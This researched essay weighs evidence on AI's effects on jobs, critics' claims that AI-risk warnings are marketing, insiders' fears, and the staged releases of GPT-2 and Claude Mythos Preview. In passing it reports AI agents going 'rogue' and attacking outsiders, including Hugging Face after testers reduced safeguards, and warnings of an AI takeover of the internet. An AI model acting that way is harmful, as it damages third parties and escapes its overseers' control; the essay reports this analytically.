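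An earlier Anthropic study, by Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory, explains how such an effect would show up. It scores jobs on "observed exposure", which is higher if AI could in theory do a job's tasks, if people use Claude for those tasks at work, and if they use it more to automate the work than to assist with it. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers calculated that they could clearly detect a doubling of unemployment from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter of occupations. By March 2026 no such rise had happened. They found that people were 14% less likely than in 2022 to find jobs in exposed occupations, but the result was barely statistically significant.

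In September Anthropic published three scenarios for 2030, with a tool that lets readers enter their own assumptions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* introduces the model behind them. In the mildest scenario, AI affects the economy much as the internet did. In the middle one, as Fortune (2026) describes it, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly by itself, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate, but unemployment reaches only 4.6%, compared with 3.8% without AI. Unemployment rises far above the level of a normal recession only in the extreme scenario, in which AI is better than people at nearly all knowledge work and creates almost no new jobs.

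Amodei's forecast resembles the most extreme of his company's scenarios. Anthropic assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and does not claim that the extreme one is likely. In its model, AI would have to do much more than half of all knowledge work before unemployment reached 10%.

### Young workers in payroll records

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed firms that stayed in those records from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

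By June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as employment of their peers in less exposed ones. For every 100 young people who worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, 89 did in June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, the number grew from 100 to 110. The 89 is 19% less than the 110, but growth in the less exposed jobs accounts for 10 of the 21 points between them, so the figure does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs.

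Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore found no sign of displacement across the whole economy.

The gap has widened more slowly than the paper's headline figures suggest. The first version, in August 2025, gave a relative decline of 13%, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised to 16% in November 2025. Both figures came from a statistical model that compared people working for the same firm in the same month, so trouble at particular firms could not explain them. The 19% comes from the simpler comparison above. By that method, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by 4 points in 11 months.

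Two patterns suggest that AI is a cause. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. The decline also affects beginners far more than experienced workers in the same occupations, which makes sense if AI is better at work that relies on book learning than at work that relies on practical experience. Neither higher interest rates nor a general slump in an industry would obviously produce both patterns.

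Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so anything else that hurt young graduates would also open a gap. But if AI replaces book learning in particular, adjusting for education would hide part of its effect. Part of the gap also opened before ChatGPT's release, around the time of the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys, and ADP's sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations.

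The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where Brynjolfsson works, cites research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that also finds a decline in junior employment. US government records show broadly similar patterns by age and industry.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu looked at recent university graduates, the group most likely to suffer if employers stop hiring beginners. They used data from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, on people aged 22–25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying. They focused on June, July and August 2026 because graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

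Fairlie and Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment in 2026. The rate was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. They also counted the "sidelined unemployed", their term for graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. This added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

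This result matters more than earlier reassuring ones because it covers a period when many businesses were using capable AI. But finding no significant rise does not rule one out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that surveys like this one are often too small to give precise results for a narrow group. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations people can do remotely. The cause could be AI, since remote jobs are mostly done on computers, or employers hiring more people abroad.

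The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measures how fast the occupational mix, meaning the share of people in each kind of job, has changed across the whole workforce since ChatGPT appeared. Brookings, which worked with the lab on its first report, reasons that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk. In October 2025 the researchers reported no "discernible disruption", according to Fortune (2025). The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but most of the shifts were already under way in 2021, before ChatGPT. A later update compared the pace with the spread of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and either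 employment or unemployment.

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling company YouGov survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and another 3–4% were not sure. About 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion.

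Three per cent of 1,250 is only about 38 people, so the true figure could easily be 2% or 4%. Applied to all 163 million employed Americans, 3% would be nearly 5 million people. But Dixon surveyed only people with jobs, so he missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still unemployed, as well as graduates who had never been hired. The survey also relied on workers knowing why they had lost their jobs, which Dixon himself considers difficult.

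### Why the findings differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. The number of young workers in an occupation can change a lot while the total barely changes. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, of whom 80 are aged 22–25. If the number of young workers falls by 11%, or about 9 people, 1% growth among the other 920 is enough to keep the occupation the same size, and a measure like the Yale Budget Lab's would show no change.

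The gap between exposed jobs and other jobs can also widen because people move from one group to the other. Suppose there are 100 young people in each group, and 5 who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The exposed jobs now have 95 people and the others 105, a relative gap of almost 10%, although nobody is out of work. Some movement of this kind could explain how the payroll gap widened to 19% without a visible rise in graduates' unemployment. An unemployment survey would also count a law graduate working in a café as employed. Such moves would still be a loss for people who had trained for years for work they can no longer get.

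Interest rates are the main rival explanation. Technology firms hired heavily when borrowing was cheap during the pandemic. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so both could have reduced hiring in the same occupations at the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though they may have contributed to its beginning. Brynjolfsson says in Fortune (2026) that the effect persists however he analyses the data, but the estimates that compare workers within the same firm have become more sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

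Employers have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, so studies of layoffs will find less displacement than studies of youth employment.

Overall, the evidence suggests that job prospects have worsened for beginners in occupations exposed to AI, and that AI is probably part of the reason, but it does not suggest that AI has noticeably raised national unemployment.

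### The "growing signs" of November 2026

In early November, reports spread that there was finally evidence of AI harming employment. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) took the story from the Financial Times, which relied on two analyses that had circulated on social media.

In a post, the financial researcher Eric Basmajian calculated that annual productivity growth in the three industries that use AI most (information, professional services and finance) had risen from 2.2% to 5.0% since 2022. He added that only about 15% of jobs seemed to be affected so far. What appeared to be an internal report from the bank Goldman Sachs showed a growing link between AI exposure and unemployment in industries outside technology, such as finance, telecommunications and administration.

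Productivity is output divided by the work that goes into it, so it can rise because people produce more or because fewer people work. If an industry's output grows by 3% in a year and its productivity by 5%, the amount of work falls by about 2%. Basmajian's figures are consistent with AI replacing workers, but also with firms cutting staff they had over-hired during the pandemic. His comparison also starts in 2022, when hardly anyone was using AI at work. The Financial Times itself gave many caveats, including that the figures cover only the United States.

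The Goldman Sachs report is more interesting because it suggests that the effect has spread beyond technology. McCrory and the Yale Budget Lab found no such link, but the findings may not conflict, because Goldman compared industries and McCrory compared kinds of job. A bank's unemployed former staff include receptionists as well as analysts, and a bad year for banking could put both out of work even if AI had no effect. If AI were raising unemployment, it should rise faster among the analysts. Until someone shows that, the report is a reason to keep checking but only weak evidence that the harm has begun.

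### Layoffs credited to AI

The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons US employers give for layoffs. According to the Miami Herald, employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 layoffs in 2025. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 10 million additional unemployed people at the low end of Amodei's forecast.

AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes, can make this count too high. A company that hired too many people or is short of money can look modern instead of badly run by saying that AI has made it more efficient. Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify linked restructurings to AI in the months before May 2026. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, was trying to become profitable when it cut 1,000 jobs and said that AI was boosting efficiency. Both reasons may be true, but a count that allows only one reason per layoff would attribute all 1,000 to AI.

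The count of job losses attributed to AI can also be too low. VandeHei and Allen reported in 2025 that many chief executives were privately holding back job advertisements until they knew whether AI could do the work, and that few wanted to admit it. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but it said the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy, as Briefly notes. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether Amazon was hiding AI's role or critics were wrong to suspect one.

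Surveys of laid-off workers do not settle how much AI has contributed to job losses. In a Gallup survey from February 2026, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. In a July survey of 1,000 laid-off Americans by the company ResumeGenius, 53% believed that AI had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. ResumeGenius used an opt-in online panel run by the survey company Pollfish, which is less reliable than Gallup's method. It is also much easier for AI to count as a contributing cause than as the main one.

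A better way to test a layoff announcement is to look at what the company did before and after it. AI probably did displace the workers if it was already doing their work when the company cut their jobs, and the company did not hire people elsewhere to do the same work. Standard Chartered, a British bank, has announced that AI will replace thousands of its administrative staff by 2030, which can be checked in this way.

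### Where the forecasts stand

Altman's expectation about entry-level jobs has proved wrong, as he admits. In 2025, a stronger version of Zuckerberg's forecast circulated, in which companies would soon no longer need mid-level programmers. That has also proved wrong, since vacancies for software engineers were growing a year later. Zuckerberg himself said only that the need would eventually fall, which could still happen.

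Amodei's forecast is behind pace 18 months into its 60-month span. If unemployment had climbed steadily from 4% towards 10%, it would now be 5.8%, but it is 4.0%. The number of entry-level jobs is not falling fast enough to meet the forecast either. If the payroll gap for young workers kept widening at its recent rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, or a little over 40% at the faster rate of half a point a month that Fortune reported in June. Both figures are relative gaps, and the actual fall in employment would be smaller.

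But being behind pace is weaker evidence against Amodei than against someone who expected gradual change. VandeHei and Allen described a common view that businesses would replace people slowly at first and then suddenly. AI has also improved a lot since 2025, so extending past trends may underestimate what happens next. Because Amodei said that AI "could" do this, even unemployment of 5% in May 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong, though it would show that his warning was a poor guide to what to expect.

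Suleyman's forecast is also behind pace, at least as a claim about what AI will be doing. The earliest date in his range is two months away, and McCrory found in July that complex work was not fully automated, because it still depended on people to direct AI and catch its mistakes. Suleyman's claim that AI will be able to match people on most professional tasks remains open until August 2027.

Total employment so far is consistent with Huang's claim that AI creates as many jobs as it displaces, but also with the claim that AI has created and displaced few jobs. His phrase "complete nonsense" goes too far, given what has happened to young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

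If Amodei is right, the first clear sign should appear in the most exposed occupations rather than in the national unemployment rate. If these occupations employed a quarter of all workers, a doubling of their unemployment rate from 3% to 6% would raise the national rate by only about 0.75 percentage points, and a shrinking labour force could partly hide that rise. Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which of their scenarios is unfolding, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

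## The commercial and reputational motives behind the claims

Many critics think AI companies make alarming claims about jobs or control because fear helps to sell AI. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for this. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

### The argument that warnings are marketing

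Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He suggests that claiming AI could end civilization also makes it seem capable of routine work such as answering emails. The tech critic Paris Marx (2026) adds in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories about rogue agents attract press coverage and impress investors.

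Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A technology that dangerous must be very powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay for power.
3. A developer therefore gains more from a warning than it loses.
4. So the warning is no evidence that the danger is real.

Serazio thinks a warning about AI can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it, but he accepts that the risks may be real. Marx is more sceptical and compares the idea of AI turning on its creators to the plot of a science fiction film.

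Some dangers don't imply useful power. An office agent that deletes contracts is dangerous because it is unreliable, and customers wouldn't pay more for that. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that AI can cause harm without being generally intelligent, and that ChatGPT can't reliably run a timer. But an AI that could take over the internet would have to be very powerful, so the argument's first step, from danger to power, holds for the warnings that critics have in mind.

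Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares rose on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows. Two months of loud warnings had evidently not scared investors away, though they may have bought the shares in spite of the warnings, because the company's products were selling well.

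It is unclear whether warnings about AI win developers more business than they lose. The journalist Karl Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, calls the coverage of Anthropic's warnings "a lot of free marketing". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the writer Brian Merchant, who thought OpenAI need not worry about frightening customers because it was selling the fearsome power of its product. But Kevin Maney (2026), in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins*, thinks executives have damaged their own market by overhyping AI and making people fear for their livelihoods. Altman had complained that people were adopting AI more slowly than he expected.

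The argument that AI developers warn of danger to sell their products is more plausible for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole. Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang have at least as much to sell as Amodei, and they mostly reassure people. Most sellers would do the opposite if fear generally helped sell AI. Warnings may help sales only for a company that also markets itself as careful. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) describes talk of extinction as a way for Anthropic to stand out from its competitors.

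### Why a motive does not settle the question

Suppose a developer with nothing to sell would warn of a danger in 80% of the cases where it was real and 10% of the cases where it was not. A listener who thought the danger 20% likely should raise that estimate to 67% after hearing a warning. Now suppose a commercial motive makes the developer also warn in half of the cases where it would otherwise have kept quiet. It then warns in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and 55% of the cases where it is not, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to only 29%.

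In this example, the motive removes most, but not all, of the warning's value as evidence. Even a worthless warning would leave the listener's estimate of the danger at 20% rather than lower it to zero. A developer's gain from a warning doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

Critics who say that a developer "would have warned anyway" could mean that it would have done so whatever the facts were, in which case listeners learn nothing from the warning. They could also mean that the developer would have warned even with nothing to gain. Its warning is then as informative as a disinterested speaker's, because the motive did not change what it said. Pointing out that Anthropic profits from its warnings does not show which of these is true of Anthropic.

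### Other reasons to warn

A reputation for worrying about AI helps a company hire. According to State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so this reputation brought in someone who helped make Anthropic's models more capable.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses AI companies of using future dangers to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He contrasts them with US cigarette companies, whose executives agreed in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. His best example is a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's words about extinction and moments later praised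 its voluntary rules. The speech shows that the warning reached politicians, but not that companies meant it as a distraction. His explanation also fits poorly with Amodei's September 2026 essay, which drew attention to an attack that had already happened.

Warnings can also support rules that burden competitors. Amodei, for example, wants a legal duty for developers to admit embedded evaluators. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would suit a leading company, because it could slow down without being overtaken. Musk signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause and founded xAI the same year, so a pause would have given his new company time to catch up.

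Frightening stories about AI can also shift blame away from its developers. Marx puts "rogue" and "escaping" in quotation marks and considers the companies a greater threat, particularly to the environment. Saying that the agents "went rogue" makes the attack on Hugging Face sound like nobody's fault, but OpenAI's own testers had reduced the safeguards. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure. That spreads the blame, but some of it falls on his own company, Anthropic, and a competitor looking for an advantage would have avoided that.

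Warnings about jobs are more directly linked to revenue. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who says AI companies promise investors that employers will replace a worker with AI, keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. If the worker earned $60,000 a year, the developer would receive $30,000. On this view, a developer that forecasts mass displacement is also forecasting its own sales. The forecast may also help cause the job losses it predicts. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted by Axios, thinks a technology executive who says people will use AI for everything is trying to get them to do so. An employer who believes the forecast may stop hiring trainees before AI can do their work.

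Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast about corporate communication, told Axios that AI executives' statements were "part fundraising" and probably "a little part ego".

### Reasons to reassure

Developers also have reasons to reassure the public. Axios connects their softer talk about jobs in the first half of 2026 with "a surge in AI hate from consumers". A company that says it will take people's jobs can expect protests, and business customers may not want their staff to associate them with it.

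Selling shares can also give companies a reason to be reassuring about AI. According to Maney, Huang complained that AI sceptics were "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would improve it. State of AI argues that banks preparing a listing try to suppress alarming statements by a client's staff. Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) mocked the problem with a list of invented risk factors, including one in which the collapse of civilization is "an acceptable cost" of the company's noble mission.

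Reassurance also helps developers avoid regulation. Zuckerberg's statement that companies already have enough reason to be careful supports his case against coordination. The industry still defends its other products as tobacco companies did, by disputing the evidence of harm. According to Kayser-Bril, experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addicting people.

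### The charge that companies understate the danger

Some critics think developers have been far too calm. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of irresponsibility because their actions don't match the danger their staff see. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon considers the companies' safety work inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and thinks private companies should not make such decisions alone.

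Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes a similar complaint about an essay in which Amodei argued for starting with transparency rules. It questions why his policy proposals are "so timid" if he believes that extreme danger is close, and argues that the mismatch makes his warnings easy to dismiss as hype. In September he asked for much more, including limits on the rate of AI progress, though he still did not propose stopping it.

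People who accuse AI companies of exaggerating danger and people who accuse them of understating it often both notice that the companies' warnings concern the future. *Generative AI is a societal disaster*, in Marx's newsletter Disconnect, remarks that the threat in the industry's earlier warnings was never a present-day one, so the warnings gave nobody a reason to stop adopting AI. That would suit a company with products to sell, because a distant danger makes its technology look important, while an immediate one might force it to withdraw a model. But someone who honestly thought the risk was low now and rising would give the same warnings. Evidence of understatement therefore has to come from cases in which a company knew about a current danger and said less than it knew. OpenAI's late acknowledgement of its agents' posts on a programmers' wiki may be one such case.

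### What the timing suggests

If share sales influence what leaders say, their statements should change as a sale approaches. In May and June 2026, when people expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon, several leaders softened their warnings about jobs. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* that on 12 September, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown and warned about a takeover of the internet. Anthropic was then weeks away from filing its prospectus. The table compares four explanations.

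| Explanation | Job warnings before a listing | Control warnings before a listing | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear sells shares | Louder | Louder | Control only |
| Fear puts investors off | Softer | Softer | Jobs only |
| Leaders choose the fears that pay | Softer, because they anger workers and voters | Louder, because they suggest power | Both |
| Leaders respond to evidence | Softer, because unemployment stayed low | Louder, because of the summer's intrusions and faster progress | Both, with an exception |

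In June, Bode predicted that talk of doom would get louder as AI companies tried to justify their valuations before going public, and he was right about control. But if fear in general helped sell shares, leaders' warnings about jobs should have become louder too, especially if investors are paying for AI that replaces workers.

The explanation that leaders choose which fears to voice fits both changes, but the changes are only weak evidence for it because it could have fitted the opposite result too. If job warnings had grown louder and control warnings softer, a critic could have said that investors like hearing about replaced workers and dislike hearing about uncontrollable products.

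Explaining the claims by evidence is less flexible than explaining them by motive, because outsiders can check the evidence. Unemployment was low in the spring of 2026, and AI agents attacked outsiders that summer. Amodei is the exception, because he became gloomier about jobs again in June although the employment figures had not worsened. His warnings about control were also growing stronger in June, before the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain the whole change. He also cited AI's growing role in building its successors, which he could see inside his company before outsiders could.

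Amodei repeated his call for pacing when Anthropic went public, and published a second essay on it 11 days later. If he had sounded the alarm to sell shares, he could have stopped once they were sold. His persistence favours sincerity, but only slightly, because the share price still matters to the company. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff could sell just 10% of their shares on the first day.

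Two changes in tone are too few to support a firm conclusion. Evidence seems to explain them better than the share sales do, but commercial motives may have affected how prominently leaders presented each danger.

### What insiders believe

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story imposed by the AI industry. The industry has spread the story, but Turing and Wiener told it decades before the industry existed. Some of today's leaders were also worried before they had an AI product to advertise. Musk posted about AI and nuclear weapons in 2014, and in February 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Such statements may still have helped to raise money, since, as Jacobin notes, these fears were part of the justification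 for founding OpenAI to compete with DeepMind.

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, about ten weeks before his employer's record share sale. He had joined that year, and employees usually earn their shares over several years, so he probably gave up a lot of money. He insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Marcus rejects the prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030 but still finds Coxon's account useful. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks that Coxon can testify to what people at both companies believe, but that some of his claims are speculative or outside his expertise. One of these claims, which Coxon made to the Wall Street Journal, is that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 in the most aggressive scenarios, so it can be checked soon.

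Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

Jacobin calls this an officially sanctioned statement. State of AI doubts that, noting that Anthropic issued no response of its own and that no bank arranging a share sale would want such a headline. State of AI has the better argument, because although the 10% figure might conceivably advertise how powerful AI is, the admission that Anthropic has no plan undermines its reputation as the careful company. Many headlines also left out Hubinger's statement that current models pose little risk, the part that would have helped sell those models.

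Hubinger's 10% estimate of the chance of extinction is a personal judgement. Nobody can calculate that chance from past cases, because there are none, and other serious researchers put it near zero. His estimate is therefore much better evidence of what he believes than of how likely extinction is.

Hubinger and Coxon are not alone. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how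 serious the risks were.

The employees' distrust of their own bosses supports the charge that companies understate the danger, since a public relations department is unlikely to have invented it. But the same employees said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale, which helps the companies' marketing. They were also anonymous, and contented employees have less reason to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

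### How sincere people can still be biased

Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose one AI researcher in ten expects a catastrophe, and those researchers are eight times as likely as others to join the company. They would make up 47% of its staff before any of them had seen a secret test result. The same process can make Meta's staff look unusually calm. Employees who changed their minds after they were hired would be better evidence, particularly if they moved in the direction their employer did not want.

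People may also believe what justifies the work they already do. Jacobin accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but argues that for people who build AI, "the risk is the justification," because they think someone worse will build it if conscientious people don't. Stanciuc describes the same reasoning more sympathetically, as a trap in which everyone thinks the risk is real but doesn't think they can stop alone.

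Motivated belief could make Hubinger's estimate of the risk too high or too low. The most comfortable belief for someone at a safety-minded developer is that AI is dangerous enough for it to matter who builds it, but not too dangerous to build. An employee would lose a sense of mission if they decided the risk was zero, and would have to resign if they decided it was 90%.

Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, told Axios that people who build AI are "so close to it" that they "lose perspective". He prefers the optimistic view that AI will not take all the jobs. But he has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so he isn't a detached observer either.

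Past warnings are a better guide to whether insiders are right, because outsiders could eventually compare some of them with what happened.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. Fearing misuse, it released only a small version at first, followed by a medium one in May, a large one in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the decision, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse the risks and benefits as the models grew.

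The feared wave of misuse did not come. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and that determined people could build such a model themselves. According to CSET, several researchers had already reproduced the work in whole or in part, and one of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI.

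Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had also released a language model in stages, so his objection was to the publicity. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that somebody had to create them.

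People often cite GPT-2 as proof that such warnings are hype, and it is a fair example of a developer overestimating a near-term danger. But it is weak evidence of a sales trick, because OpenAI had no product on sale in 2019, though it was looking for investors. OpenAI had also said only that misuse was possible, and it kept to a release schedule that let outsiders check its claims. It reasonably expected misuse to become more likely as models' output became more reliable and coherent.

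### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic had much more to gain when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, several months before its expected listing. In the model's safety report, Anthropic said it had decided "not to make it generally available" because of a large increase in capabilities. It instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software, and offered them up to $100 million of free use.

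Sceptics objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims it prevented them from checking. One reaction published in Marcus's newsletter was that the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know how much people had helped it. Even some sympathetic observers were unsure. Rob Wiblin, whose podcast had helped to publicise the danger, put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

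The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up from earlier ones, particularly in simulated attacks with many stages. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and separately assessed the two skills in which Anthropic had claimed a leap.

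Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, for example by finding the input that makes a program run an attacker's code. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In one of the UK institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

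Some sceptics claimed that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that they had an understandable reason, because some published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also too easy to distinguish the two models.

The evidence was much weaker for the other skill, finding unknown flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security company AISLE said that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

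The software library curl was a harder test because people and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools at finding problems. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered most.

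Anthropic was right about the model's ability to exploit flaws, but had not shown a comparable leap in its ability to find them. Epoch AI rejected the claim that these abilities were just "hype", and expected that making them widely available would force companies to fix flaws much faster. Anthropic had a stronger commercial motive in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019, yet its warning proved more accurate, so a reader who judged the two warnings by motive alone would have put more trust in the less accurate one.

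Nine weeks after the restriction, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had previously considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic gave a version with fewer of them, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. Anthropic therefore kept restricting the ability it had warned about while selling the rest, which weakens the argument that the restriction was publicity for a later launch. Whether nine weeks was long enough depends on how well the safeguards work, which outsiders can test by trying to get past them.

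## What developers say when the law holds them to it

People who bought shares in Anthropic's offering can claim compensation if the prospectus misled them. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that the company would now have to describe it in a document its officers and directors sign. The law does make some statements legally riskier, but it punishes companies far more for telling investors too little about a danger than for telling them too much.

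### What a misleading prospectus costs

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable if the filing that contains its prospectus misstates an important fact or omits one that investors needed. Suppose someone pays $100 for a share in the offering, and it falls to $60 when news of a concealed accident comes out. The buyer can claim up to $40 from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they checked the facts with reasonable care. Investors can also sue over an essay, but only for fraud, and they must prove that the author knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

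Companies face less legal risk when they state opinions than when they state facts. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere statement of belief in a securities filing is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still be misleading if the company leaves out facts that undermine it.

The government does not vouch for the claims in Anthropic's filing. The cover states that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a crime. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) wanted the SEC to stop the sale, partly because the filing's footnotes revealed nearly $900 billion of spending commitments and nobody had formally audited the 2026 results. But the SEC's job is mainly to make companies disclose such things so that investors can decide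 whether to buy.

US law also bars a company from offering its shares to the general public before it files publicly, and the SEC counts publicity that raises interest in the shares as an offer. In 2004 the software company Salesforce had to postpone its listing after a newspaper profiled its chief executive. When Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026, it announced this in two short paragraphs that did not mention its products, under a rule that permits such limited notices.

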